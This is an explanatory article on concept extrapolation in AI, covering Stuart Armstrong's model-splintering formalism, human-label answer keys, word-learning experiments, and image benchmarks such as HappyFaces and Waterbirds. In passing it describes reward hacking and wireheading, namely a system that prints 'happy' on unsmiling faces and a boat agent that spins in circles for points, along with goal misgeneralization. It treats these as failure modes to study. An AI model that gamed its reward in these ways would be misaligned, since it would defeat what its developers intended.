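# Concept extrapolation in AI systems: testbeds and evaluation methods

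## What concept extrapolation means and why it has to be tested

Concept extrapolation is the extension of a concept learned from limited examples to cases that those examples did not settle. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some cases are ordinary, such as when a vision system trained only on images of adults has to classify a child. Others are remote. The introduction to *Concept Extrapolation*, an online sequence of posts, gives the example of a system that has to define a human being in terms of quantum fields. According to the same introduction, concept extrapolation is needed because training data never cover everything a system will encounter.

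A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. Developers usually train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, on labeled data, which consists of examples paired with the correct answer. Suppose the examples are photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY printed on it and belongs to the first category, and every unsmiling face has the word SAD and belongs to the second. After training, the classifier sorts all of them correctly. Then someone shows it a smiling face marked SAD. It will choose the first category if it learned to go by the expression, but the second if it learned to go by the letters. The company Aligned AI built a public dataset, HappyFaces, on this design.

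Training accuracy cannot show which rule the classifier learned. The expression and the word match in every training picture, so a rule that follows the expression and a rule that follows the word give identical answers, and both score 100 percent. Developers often hold back part of their data to catch a program that has merely memorized its examples, but this does not help here, because the expression and the word match in the held-back pictures too.

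Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several rules that give different answers on other data. Each rule is a candidate concept, and a picture that two of them classify differently is a conflict case. The smiling face marked SAD is also out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that may affect the answer. If the developers wanted the program to recognize expressions, the link between the printed word and the category is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. With the same pictures, the smile would be the spurious feature if the developers had wanted a program that reads captions.

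Training tends to favor the simplest feature that separates the examples. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical classifier trained to tell wolves photographed on snow from foxes photographed on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is a white background versus a green one, so the classifier may learn that and fail on a wolf in a meadow. The primer also cites a real program that appeared to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains. Chest drains treat pneumothorax, so the program was picking out patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

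There can be more than two candidates. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher most closely associated with concept extrapolation, gave an example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He described a set of images with one handwritten digit above another, always zero over zero or one over one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program that works on pixels has hundreds, since the upper left curve of a single zero is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. Which features are worth separating depends on the images the program is given next. If many of them contain a zero over a one, it is useful to separate top from bottom. If they contain digits whose left and right halves disagree, it is useful to separate left from right. Unlabeled data, which are examples without answers attached, can therefore show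 which features vary separately, but not which feature the developers meant.

### From a repainted car to relativity

Armstrong calls what happens to the classifier's concept model splintering. The features or concepts used to define a goal break down when the world, or the system's model of it, changes. Concept extrapolation is the response to this. In the AXRP interview, he put the cases on a continuum. At one end is a car painted a new color, which is still a car, and there is only one sensible way to extend the concept. At the other end are changes in a theory's account of what the world is made of. The concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly descends from the old one. The descent is less clear for temperature, whose successor concepts include both a quantity in physics (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt difference between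 a hot day and a cold one.

New technology can splinter a concept, just as new theory can. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death. People once defined it as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with the other features of dying. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart the heart, and the definition had to shift toward the brain. A police system trained on the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues say that extrapolating a concept well means extending it to the new environment while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They don't offer a way to measure how much of the meaning is kept, which testers need.

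Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to the concepts on which goals, rewards or preferences rest. The face classifier becomes an example if a system is rewarded for producing happy pictures. In Armstrong's version, the system gains the ability to edit the text on its images and produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. He meant this as a toy model of wireheading, in which a system takes control of the signal that measures its success. A new ability can separate two features that had always gone together, even if nothing outside the system changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

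Concepts that carry values are harder to extend than purely factual ones. Armstrong (2026) explains in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that scientists can drop a concept that has stopped being useful, as they dropped vitalism, the belief in a special life force. But a system told to avoid human suffering must not drop "suffering" because its new model of the world works better without it. People face the same problem. In *“Generalised” models*, an undated set of slides, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who had strong preferences but did not have to choose between them while Yugoslavia existed.

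### Armstrong's formalism

Armstrong also tried to put all of these cases into one mathematical form. Each of his models has a set of features *F*, a range of situations *E* in which it is meant to work, and a probability distribution *Q* that describes how the features are related. For a gas in a room, the features might be pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and *Q* would be the ideal gas law, which can be used to calculate some of these quantities from the others.

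The modeler then learns more and moves to a second model with an extra feature, the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from one gas to another. A translation, *q*, maps each situation in the new model to the situation in the old one that it refines. Several new situations usually map to the same old one, since "a liter of gas at this temperature and pressure" could be nitrogen or oxygen. The last step is to carry the new model's probabilities back through *q* and compare them with the old ones. If they match exactly, the new model has only added detail. If they don't, it has also exposed errors in the old model, and the size of the mismatch measures how much the two models differ.

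Goals fit into the same scheme. Let *R* be a reward defined on the old features. A restatement of it, *R\**, has to agree with it wherever the old model applied, so that *R\**(*e\**) = *R*(*q*(*e\**)) for each new situation *e\** that has an old counterpart. Armstrong's worked example has two kinds of object: red, smooth, dark cubes and blue, furred, glowing eggs. The original reward counts red things. A reward that counts smooth things agrees with it on every object seen so far, and so does one that counts cubes, or dark things, or any weighted mixture

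α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

As long as the features occur together, the weights make no difference. Armstrong's slides include a red, dark, furred egg, which counts as 1 if all the weight is on color, 0 if it is all on shape, and one half if the weights are equal. The reward has splintered, because it has more than one natural restatement and they disagree.

Without the word "natural", every reward would splinter at once, since a rule that counts all red objects except one particular egg also passes the agreement condition. Armstrong ties naturalness to simplicity but does not set a threshold, so the formalism describes the classifier's problem exactly without solving it. In 2022 he told AXRP that the scheme might be too general, that it was easy to construct toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, and that he did not know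 whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. He considered the difficulty of extending human values safely "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one", which is the reason to build tests.

Armstrong's 2026 posts keep the features and the distribution and add a procedure. He now calls the aim value generalization, meaning an AI's ability to extend human values and preferences correctly to situations that neither it nor people have seen before. His formal version starts with an algorithm that takes an agent's current features and history and returns better features. For value generalization, the algorithm must also return a restated goal. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent might correctly find by exploring that spinning in circles forever earns the most points. A system that generalizes values must also work out that nobody wanted the boat to do that.

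### Three questions a test can ask

Armstrong divides the task into parts that can be tested separately: whether the system detects that its concept no longer settles the case, whether it finds the relevant candidate concepts, and whether it then chooses well among them or consults a person effectively.

It is hard for a system to notice when it has left familiar ground, because almost every situation is new in some respect. Filan gave the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows longer nearly every day. Each day's inputs come from a world with a longer blockchain than any in the training data, and a perverse rule could tell the system to reverse its values at a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, and he wanted to rule out pointless reversals by appealing to simplicity and to what people say about how their own values should behave. When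 Filan asked how to write that as code, Armstrong sketched a process that would minimize a combined penalty over several such criteria, but he did not specify it further. The 2026 version requires the system to recognize that it has left familiar ground in a way that matters to values. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input would fail this requirement, and so would a face classifier that labels the smiling face marked SAD with full confidence, even if it happened to choose the label its developers wanted.

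In 2022, Armstrong considered finding the candidate rules the most important step. Most machine learning systems produce only one rule, so they may never produce the right one. He thought most of the problem would be solved once a system trained on videos of happy people had identified both making more such videos and making actual people happy as possible goals. Filan answered that the system would still have to filter out the crazy extrapolations. With the stacked digits, for example, a program that listed hundreds of rules could include the intended one by luck. A test of this ability should therefore examine the rules themselves and limit how many a system may submit.

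Choosing between candidates requires information that the training examples do not contain. With two candidates for the faces, one human label on a conflict case is enough, provided that the system asks about such a case. A label for another smiling face marked HAPPY would not distinguish them. Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap for present systems, partly because he expects it to stop working once AI systems are much more capable. This method is still the easiest to test, since the tester can count the questions and see whether the answers helped.

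A program could have one of these abilities without the other. It could decline to answer on every conflict case without identifying what the conflict is about, or it could learn both rules and never flag a picture on which they give different answers.

### How this differs from ordinary robustness

Researchers have long tested whether classifiers still work when their data changes. They blur or darken photographs, or collect them from a new place, and then count the errors. In these tests, researchers treat the intended rule as known. A blurred smile is still a smile, so a classifier that misses it has failed to apply the rule. When a smiling face has the word SAD written on it, however, it is unclear which rule the classifier should apply, and going by the word is consistent with its training. Marking that answer wrong is fair only if the test gave the classifier a way to find out what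 people wanted, or credit for saying that it could not tell.

Franklin and colleagues treat model splintering as a variation on out-of-distribution behavior, and they recommend that policymakers encourage regular testing across a wide range of data distributions. This advice is sound, but varied data alone will not expose the problem. The test data must also deliberately include cases where the candidate concepts imply different labels. If the word matched the expression in every photograph, the face classifier could score well on photographs from ten countries whichever of the two it had learned to detect.

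### Where the term comes from

Armstrong developed the idea of model splintering while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He and Rebecca Gorman later limited "splintering" to the breakdown and called the repair "extrapolation", with a version of each term for values. The two founded Aligned AI in 2022 to work on the problem. Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton joined them as coauthors of the 2023 primer, with affiliations at University College London, Cambridge and Aligned AI.

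The people who defined the problem have also had a commercial interest in solving it. Armstrong told AXRP that Aligned AI began with image classification because it looked like the easiest place to start and had possible commercial uses. The company's own method for the task is proprietary. In 2026 Armstrong was seeking funds for a new research organization or company, and was leaning toward a company. He argued that the work could make AI systems more capable in dangerous ways, and that a firm is better placed than an academic group to keep it private. The worry may be reasonable, but secrecy would also keep outsiders from checking whether the methods work. A public dataset such as HappyFaces is easier to trust in this respect because anyone can run a rival method on it.

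## Deciding which extension of a concept is correct

A test's scores mean little without a sound answer key, even if the test is public and anyone can rerun it. For cases that the original examples left open, someone has to decide whether there is a correct answer and, if so, what it is.

Some concepts have one clearly correct extension. A repainted car is still a car, and a tester can safely mark any other answer wrong. Temperature can be extended in at least two ways, as the physicist's quantity or as felt warmth, and these can give different answers. The metal nails in a sauna bench feel hotter than the wood around them, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. An answer key that accepted only one of these answers would penalize a reasonable system.

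Other concepts have no successor in later theories. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of the ancient Greek elements "air" and "fire", which have no counterpart in modern physics. Some of the Greeks' predictions still hold, such as that a rock tossed into a pond will fall. Filan objected that he still uses both words, and that people would mostly agree about which things around them are air. Armstrong asked whether the gas on another planet would count. A tester could write an answer key for which things in a kitchen are air, but not for whether Titan's atmosphere is. Testers therefore have to decide for each test item whether a right answer exists.

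### Stipulation, majority labels and the spread of answers

The easiest way to get an answer key is to have the designer decide which concept is intended. A designer who prints SAD on a smiling face knows which label each candidate rule gives it, and can declare that facial expression is the intended concept.

Stipulating the correct label becomes less convincing as the items get stranger. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-Far to test how classifiers trained on ten everyday categories handle more distant images. In it, ibexes and gazelles count as deer, and zebras count as horses. A zoologist would call an ibex a goat and a gazelle an antelope. With only ten labels available, "deer" may be the best choice for both, but choosing it is a decision about how far to extend the concept, so a classifier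 that is uncertain about the ibex is not obviously wrong.

A second method is to ask several people and keep the most common label. This works if people share one concept and the minority answers are mistakes. Peterson and colleagues argued that it otherwise distorts training, because a classifier should do well on average over all the labels people would give an image. The most common label can replace that full set only if everyone would choose it.

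They instead kept every answer. They recruited 2,571 people online to label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten labels. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75 percent on these checks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, and gives the share of people who chose each category for each image.

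These shares were also useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network on them and compared the results with training on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on ImageNet-Far. Cross-entropy, an error measure that heavily penalizes misplaced confidence, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. The accuracy gains were small but larger on the more distant ImageNet-Far images, which suggests that the way people disagree about a picture contains some information about how its category extends.

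A single label is usually adequate for an image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored every CIFAR-10 test image by how uncertain its human labels were, and more than 80 percent scored below 0.1. It also found that as classifiers improve, people disagree about a larger share of the images they still get wrong. Labels chosen by majority vote are therefore least reliable for judging the errors that good systems still make.

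People can agree on how to classify an image even when it is unlike anything in the training data. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that every CIFAR-10 test image falls outside the convex hull of the training images, meaning that no weighted average of training images reproduces it. In that geometric sense every test image requires extrapolation, yet people agree about most of them.

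CIFAR-10H is limited as a test of concepts because its images are only 32 pixels on a side. Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary, so much of the disagreement may be about what is in the picture. A test of concept extrapolation needs disagreement about what counts as, say, a deer. Everyone can see the smiling face marked SAD clearly, for example, but they may still put it in different categories. A tester should therefore use clear images, and might also ask people how sure they are. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments in which people were less confident when they extrapolated than when they filled in between known cases, and in which their confidence tracked how often they were right.

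### How people extend a new word

Psychologists teach people made-up words to study how they extend a new concept, which sorting pictures into ten familiar categories does not show. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) asked 22 students to help a puppet that spoke a different language. The students saw one or three photographs of objects with a name such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from an array of 24 objects. The array always held eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. If the example was a Dalmatian, its eight animals were two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds and four other animals.

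Xu and Tenenbaum repeated the experiment with three- and four-year-olds, using toys. Their second version for children fixed several problems with the first. In it, the experimenter asked about ten objects one at a time. When she showed a child only one example, she named it three times, so that the child heard the word as often as children who saw three examples. The table gives the share of the remaining objects that people accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

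| Examples shown | Adults: same everyday kind (other dogs) | Adults: same broad class (other animals) | Children: same everyday kind | Children: same broad class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow kind (three Dalmatians) | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of one everyday kind (three breeds of dog) | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three of one broad class (three different animals) | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

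The drop from 76 to 16 percent is the most informative result. Two extra Dalmatians rule nothing out, since every meaning that fits three Dalmatians also fits one. But if "fep" meant dogs in general, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum put this into a formula that they call the size principle. If the examples are a random sample from the concept, the probability of seeing *n* particular examples under a hypothesis *h* that covers them all is

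p(examples | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ.

Suppose there are ten dogs for every Dalmatian, and a learner starts out thinking a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dogs" as "Dalmatians". Seeing the word used for one Dalmatian favors "Dalmatians" by 10 to 1, so "dogs" is still twice as likely. Three such examples favor "Dalmatians" by 1,000 to 1, which makes it 50 times as likely as "dogs".

This gives testers a principled answer key for some items, but the key depends on how the teacher picked the examples. If the teacher showed three Dalmatians because she owned no other dogs, the learner should not narrow the concept to Dalmatians. For the face classifier, the formula increasingly favors the rule "smiling and marked HAPPY" as the number of training pictures grows, because that rule covers fewer pictures than either "smiling" or "marked HAPPY" alone. The combined rule puts the smiling face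 marked SAD in neither category, which a test that allows only two answers would count as a failure.

Later experiments have made the human data look less stable. *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (2016) discusses a study in which the narrowing effect reversed when the experimenters showed the objects one after another instead of together. Lewis and Frank ran 12 larger online experiments, published in 2018, and found the effect with both kinds of presentation. But the effect disappeared or reversed when people saw the sets of three before the single example. Xu and Tenenbaum had always shown adults the single examples first. Their results with children are less open to this criticism, because each child saw either single examples or sets of three, but not both.

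For now, a vision model's measure of how similar a new object is to the examples is a poor substitute for human answers. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalyzed the answers of Lewis and Frank's 520 participants using eight trained vision models. Within the taught class, people were less likely to extend a word to images that were further from the examples, and this held for all eight models. But distance did not explain how the choice of examples changed people's answers. People extended a word to 1.1 percent of the other animals (or vegetables, or vehicles) after three examples of one narrow kind and to 77.5 percent after three examples from across the class, although the average distances differed only modestly. Vera mainly measured the distance to the average of the examples, but a later check that used distances to the individual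 examples did not capture the effect either. Measures taken from other layers of the models might do better.

### Rules that flip at an arbitrary point

Xu and Tenenbaum include among the possible meanings of "dog" a category of things that are dogs if first observed before next Monday and cats if first observed later. Every dog seen so far fits this meaning. Philosophers call this the "grue" problem, after the word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Any finite set of data fits some rule that changes for cases not yet observed.

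Neither more data nor the size principle can remove the problem. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner began by treating every possible set of objects as an equally likely meaning, the best hypothesis would be that "fep" refers only to the three example Dalmatians, because the smallest set that contains the examples is always the examples themselves. Learners can generalize only if their prior (the probabilities they start with) gives almost no weight to most logically possible rules.

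Filan's example of the Bitcoin blockchain, from the AXRP interview, raises the same difficulty for values. Someone who wants a high bank balance could be taken to want a high balance always, or to want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong had suggested handling rival extensions conservatively, for example by adding up the logarithms of how well each is satisfied, so that the system does not sacrifice one entirely to another. Filan pointed out that once the blockchain reaches the critical length, no outcome is good under both extensions. Armstrong accepted that this kind of compromise does not really work for strictly opposed values.

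His better reply was that if a person wanted their balance to fall after a certain date, this should leave some trace in what they say or do, such as talk of cashing out then. If there is no trace, and nothing relevant has changed, the system should ignore the possibility that the preference will flip, just as scientists ignore the possibility that the laws of nature will.

This is sensible advice, but it leaves two problems open. First, it doesn't explain how to decide which new features are "relevant". A longer blockchain and the sudden loss of everyone's consciousness would both be new features of the world, and Filan asked how a system would tell that only one of them matters. Armstrong said that human judgment is very clear about this, which is true, but then the answer comes from human judgment. Second, the absence of a trace is evidence against a flip only if we already expect flips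 to leave traces. A rule that flips without warning fits the evidence just as well as the steady rule.

Armstrong hoped that many of the odd rules would cancel out. Filan objected that if a system averages "value human happiness tomorrow" with "value the opposite tomorrow", it gets zero and stops valuing anything. Armstrong answered that the system should average over departures from the steady pattern, so that suddenly caring twice as much about human life and suddenly not caring at all cancel out. Filan asked how a model would represent these two departures as equally likely without someone declaring that they are. Armstrong compared this to the ordinary problem of induction and relied on simplicity and on how rarely human values reverse.

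Testers likewise cannot prove that the blockchain is irrelevant to a bank balance, but they can write down in advance which features they consider irrelevant, so that anyone who disagrees can see which choice they dispute.

### When the concept carries a value

Closer observation sometimes settles a doubtful case of a factual concept, as when a biologist tests whether an animal is a deer. Observation does less to settle what people want. Armstrong acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that nobody can derive values from behavior without assuming something about how the two are related.

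*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she likes fast food better.

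Many AI methods for learning what people want are open to this mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from a person's path, ζ, to the reward *R* that best explains it. The standard version assumes that the person planned the path using the true workings of the world, *T*. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things together, the reward and the person's own simplified picture of the world, *T̃*, which they call a construal. By Bayes' rule,

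P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) · P(*R*, *T̃*).

They also limit how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the construal. The loss is at most γ|*R*|ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between *T* and *T̃*, where γ is the weight on future rewards. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. In the worst case, a small misunderstanding about someone's concepts can therefore lead to a large error about their goals if the task rewards planning far ahead.

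Rane and colleagues then tested the idea in small mazes whose blocks contained passable notches. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, a walker preferred a pink goal but did not understand notches, and could reach pink in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The researchers showed the same paths to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to the joint method's. This was an easy version of the problem because each walker either understood notches or did not, whereas real people can misunderstand a situation in ways that no researcher has listed.

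In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can try to align values. The same applies to people who label test items. Someone who overlooked the printed word on a smiling face would give the same label as someone who read the word and decided it didn't matter. Only the second person has judged the conflict case, so the tester should check what people noticed.

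Even perfect knowledge of people's concepts would not always determine a single correct extension. Armstrong told AXRP that a fairly straight line leads from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He regards this as a successful extrapolation, although an answer key based on what the phrase's writers intended would count it as an error. He thinks human rights have been easy to extend because the boundary of the human species is clear, and that the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where it is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be harder to apply. Legal equality is a compromise between many conflicting feelings about fairness, and Armstrong suspects that a society starting again from the same feelings could arrive at a different concept. He also noticed a circularity, since judging that a value has been extended well is itself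 a value judgment, which has to be extended too.

One approach is to define the correct extension as the one people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this under the name coherent extrapolated volition. Armstrong has objected that idealizing a person could lead to a bad result. A simpler problem for testers is that they can't ask the idealized person to label anything.

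When Armstrong announced Aligned AI's plans online in 2022, a commenter asked how he would know he had solved value extrapolation. Armstrong said the proof would have to come from the inner workings of the algorithm and theorems about it, not from behavior alone. He compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. NASA had not done it yet, but it had solved many of the component problems and had a plan that engineers could try to find flaws in.

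On this model, he listed six kinds of evidence: (1) the method works wherever people can test it completely, as when an AI successfully runs a school from a list of moral principles; (2) it works on testable parts of more complicated situations; (3) researchers have models of how it behaves in extreme situations, and strong arguments that those models are correct; (4) they have a much better theory of value extrapolation; (5) they have tried hard to break the method and failed; and (6) they have looked inside the system with interpretability tools, which expose a network's internal workings, and found what they expected.

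The commenter replied that most of this was not new, since researchers already wanted systems that behave well in tests and under attack, and already wanted to look inside them. The commenter thought only the theoretical evidence would be a real advance, but doubted that anyone could get it, because predicting how values extend seemed about as hard as understanding machine generalization as a whole. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel. Familiar evidence can still be convincing, though. A bigger weakness is that the behavioral tests can't be scored until someone decides which answers are correct, and people who agree on a list of moral principles can still disagree about that, as parents might about whether a school is well run.

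Another commenter questioned whether people are reliable judges. Armstrong had cited human skill at extending values as a reason for optimism in his announcement. The commenter pointed out that people have shown this skill while living among many others like themselves, where cooperation pays and those who go badly wrong usually lose power before they can do much harm. Nobody knows how well people would do without these constraints. Armstrong answered that he did not put much weight on the point, except as something to investigate. The doubt limits what a survey can establish. A survey about an unfamiliar kind of society, or about a very powerful AI, would record what people think now, and there is little evidence that their opinions about such cases are a good guide.

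### An item on which 60 of 100 people say yes

Suppose a tester shows 100 people the training pictures and then the smiling face marked SAD, and asks whether this last picture belongs in the first category. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. Three systems assign the same picture "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.45.

Under majority scoring, the correct answer is yes, and a system passes if it assigns yes a probability above 0.5. To score against the distribution of answers, the tester can use the cross-entropy measure from Peterson and colleagues. For this item, the score is −[0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the system's probability of yes and lower scores are better.

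| System's probability of "yes" | Scored by majority | Scored by spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 1.85 |
| 0.60 | correct | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 0.72 |

The most confident system passes under the first rule but comes last by a wide margin under the second, where the system that failed the first rule is almost as good as the best one. Majority scoring looks especially weak here because the majority is uncertain. With 100 people, the margin of error on 60 percent is about 10 points. CIFAR-10H averages 51 people per image, which raises the margin to about 13 points, so a second survey could easily produce a majority for no.

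Scoring by the spread of answers is therefore better if each person found the picture ambiguous. But the same 60 to 40 split could come from 60 people who always go by the expression and 40 who always go by the word. An answer of 0.60 would then match no one's concept, and the system would do better to offer both rules and ask which one its user meant. The totals are the same in both situations, so the tester should show the same people several conflict cases and record each person's answers separately. If the same 40 people say no every time, the item needs two answer keys, one for each concept.

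## Building an image test in which two concepts come apart

A tester who has an answer key for each candidate concept still needs items on which the keys differ. Such items are easiest to make with pictures. A designer can put either word on either face, so the two features vary independently. People can read a word and see a smile at a glance, so there is little doubt about the correct answer under each key. Training also takes little data and compute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a well-known test from only 4,795 training pictures, and they started with a network already trained on other images.

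Armstrong chose images because they were easy to work with. He told AXRP that image classification was not particularly relevant to alignment, but that his theory had reached a point where he wanted practical results to inform it. He had also considered starting with CoinRun, a simple platform game. A method that cannot separate a smile from a printed word has little chance with a concept like "human flourishing", but passing the image test is only weak evidence that a method could handle harder concepts.

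### HappyFaces, step by step

Aligned AI introduced HappyFaces in an online post, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image pairs one of two facial expressions with one of two words, which gives four combinations. The labeled set contains only the two combinations in which the word matches the expression.

The unlabeled set contains all four combinations, including the conflict cases missing from the labeled set. Entrants may train on these pictures, but they aren't told the answers or which combination each picture belongs to. The share of conflict cases is called the mix rate, and the tester can vary it. If there are 10,000 unlabeled pictures and the mix rate is 10 percent, 1,000 are conflict cases, with about 500 smiling faces marked SAD and 500 unsmiling faces marked HAPPY if the two kinds are equally common. The other 9,000 repeat the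 pattern of the labeled set, so they give no evidence that the expression and the word can disagree. At a mix rate of 1 percent, there would be only about 50 conflict cases of each kind. Aligned AI considers a method more impressive the fewer conflict cases it needs, and ultimately wants one that can detect the disagreement from a single picture.

The validation set, which developers use to check their work, has equal numbers of all four combinations, so half of its pictures are conflict cases. In a set of 4,000 pictures, a program that had learned only to read would get all 4,000 words right but only 2,000 expressions. Aligned AI also withheld a similar test set, which makes it harder for entrants to tune their methods to the test pictures.

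The HappyFaces program has to produce two classifiers from these materials, one for expressions and one for words. This is much simpler than the situation Aligned AI has in mind, in which an agent keeps learning while it works. The program retrains only once, on the whole unlabeled set, and has only two rules to find.

One commenter thought the task looked more like clustering (sorting unlabeled data into natural groups) than coping with unfamiliar data. A program could sort the pictures into four groups, use the labels to recognize the two familiar ones, and then match the other two groups to them in both possible ways. The commenter didn't expect this method to win, but the objection is fair. An entrant could use the method only because the designers put exactly two features in the pictures, each with two values, and entrants know this in advance.

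Another commenter, who was planning a hackathon around the dataset, asked how to stop entrants from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the face and another on the text. The designers suggested asking entrants not to, because cropping relies on a person's own knowledge of what the features are. The first commenter replied that a customer buying a safety product would want that kind of knowledge built in. Aligned AI accepted this, but explained that HappyFaces was a toy model of a monitoring tool, which would help engineers when features separated in ways they had not expected. This makes sense, since nobody can crop out a feature they haven't thought of. It would still be safer to make pictures in which cropping does not work.

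### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds image test by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The photographs came from a collection that included an exact outline of each bird. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95 percent of landbirds on land scenes.

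The remaining 5 percent make Waterbirds a different kind of test from HappyFaces. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists 184 landbirds on water in the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues count 56 waterbirds on land. These 240 conflict cases are labeled, and a rule based on the background gets all of them wrong, so the training data settle which concept the designers meant. Waterbirds therefore tests whether the program gives enough weight to a small amount of evidence.

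Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network in the ordinary way until it classified every training picture correctly, including the 240 exceptions. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, but it got only 60.0 percent right in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had apparently memorized the exceptions without learning the rule behind them.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, provides a similar test without cutting and pasting images. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, and about 98 percent of the men are not blond. The same kind of network was 94.8 percent accurate on average but 41.1 percent accurate on its worst combination of hair color and gender.

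Waterbirds and CelebA differ most in how well a tester can measure accuracy on the rare cases. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each bird type on land backgrounds and half on water, so that there would be enough exceptions to estimate accuracy reliably. They could not do this for CelebA because they had no way to produce more photos of blond men.

Waterbirds would be easy to turn into a test of concept extrapolation. A commenter on the HappyFaces post suggested filtering Waterbirds to make its correlation perfect, which would give a more natural dataset that was just as hard. This would mean removing the 240 exceptions and training on the other 4,555 pictures. The tester could then put the exceptions, without their labels, into an unlabeled set as conflict cases, though the two kinds of conflict case would be unequal in number. Success on one version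 of Waterbirds does not guarantee success on the other. *Towards Last-layer Retraining* reports that two methods designed for perfect correlations do worse on data like the original Waterbirds, where the correlation has exceptions.

Some of the labels in Waterbirds are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that two methods did better on a deliberately shifted version of the dataset than on the original. The paper attributes this odd result to a known error: three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds.

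### One object's shape with another's texture

In a third design, both features belong to the same object, and people take the test as well as networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied whether convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, recognize objects by shape or by surface pattern. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so accuracy on such photographs cannot show which one a network uses.

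Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing the texture, using silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people. But networks often fail on pictures unlike their training data, so this result did not show that they had been relying on texture. The researchers needed conflict cases that still resembled natural images.

The test images were made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. Only pictures that all four networks classified correctly were used. Style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the style of another, combined them into 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

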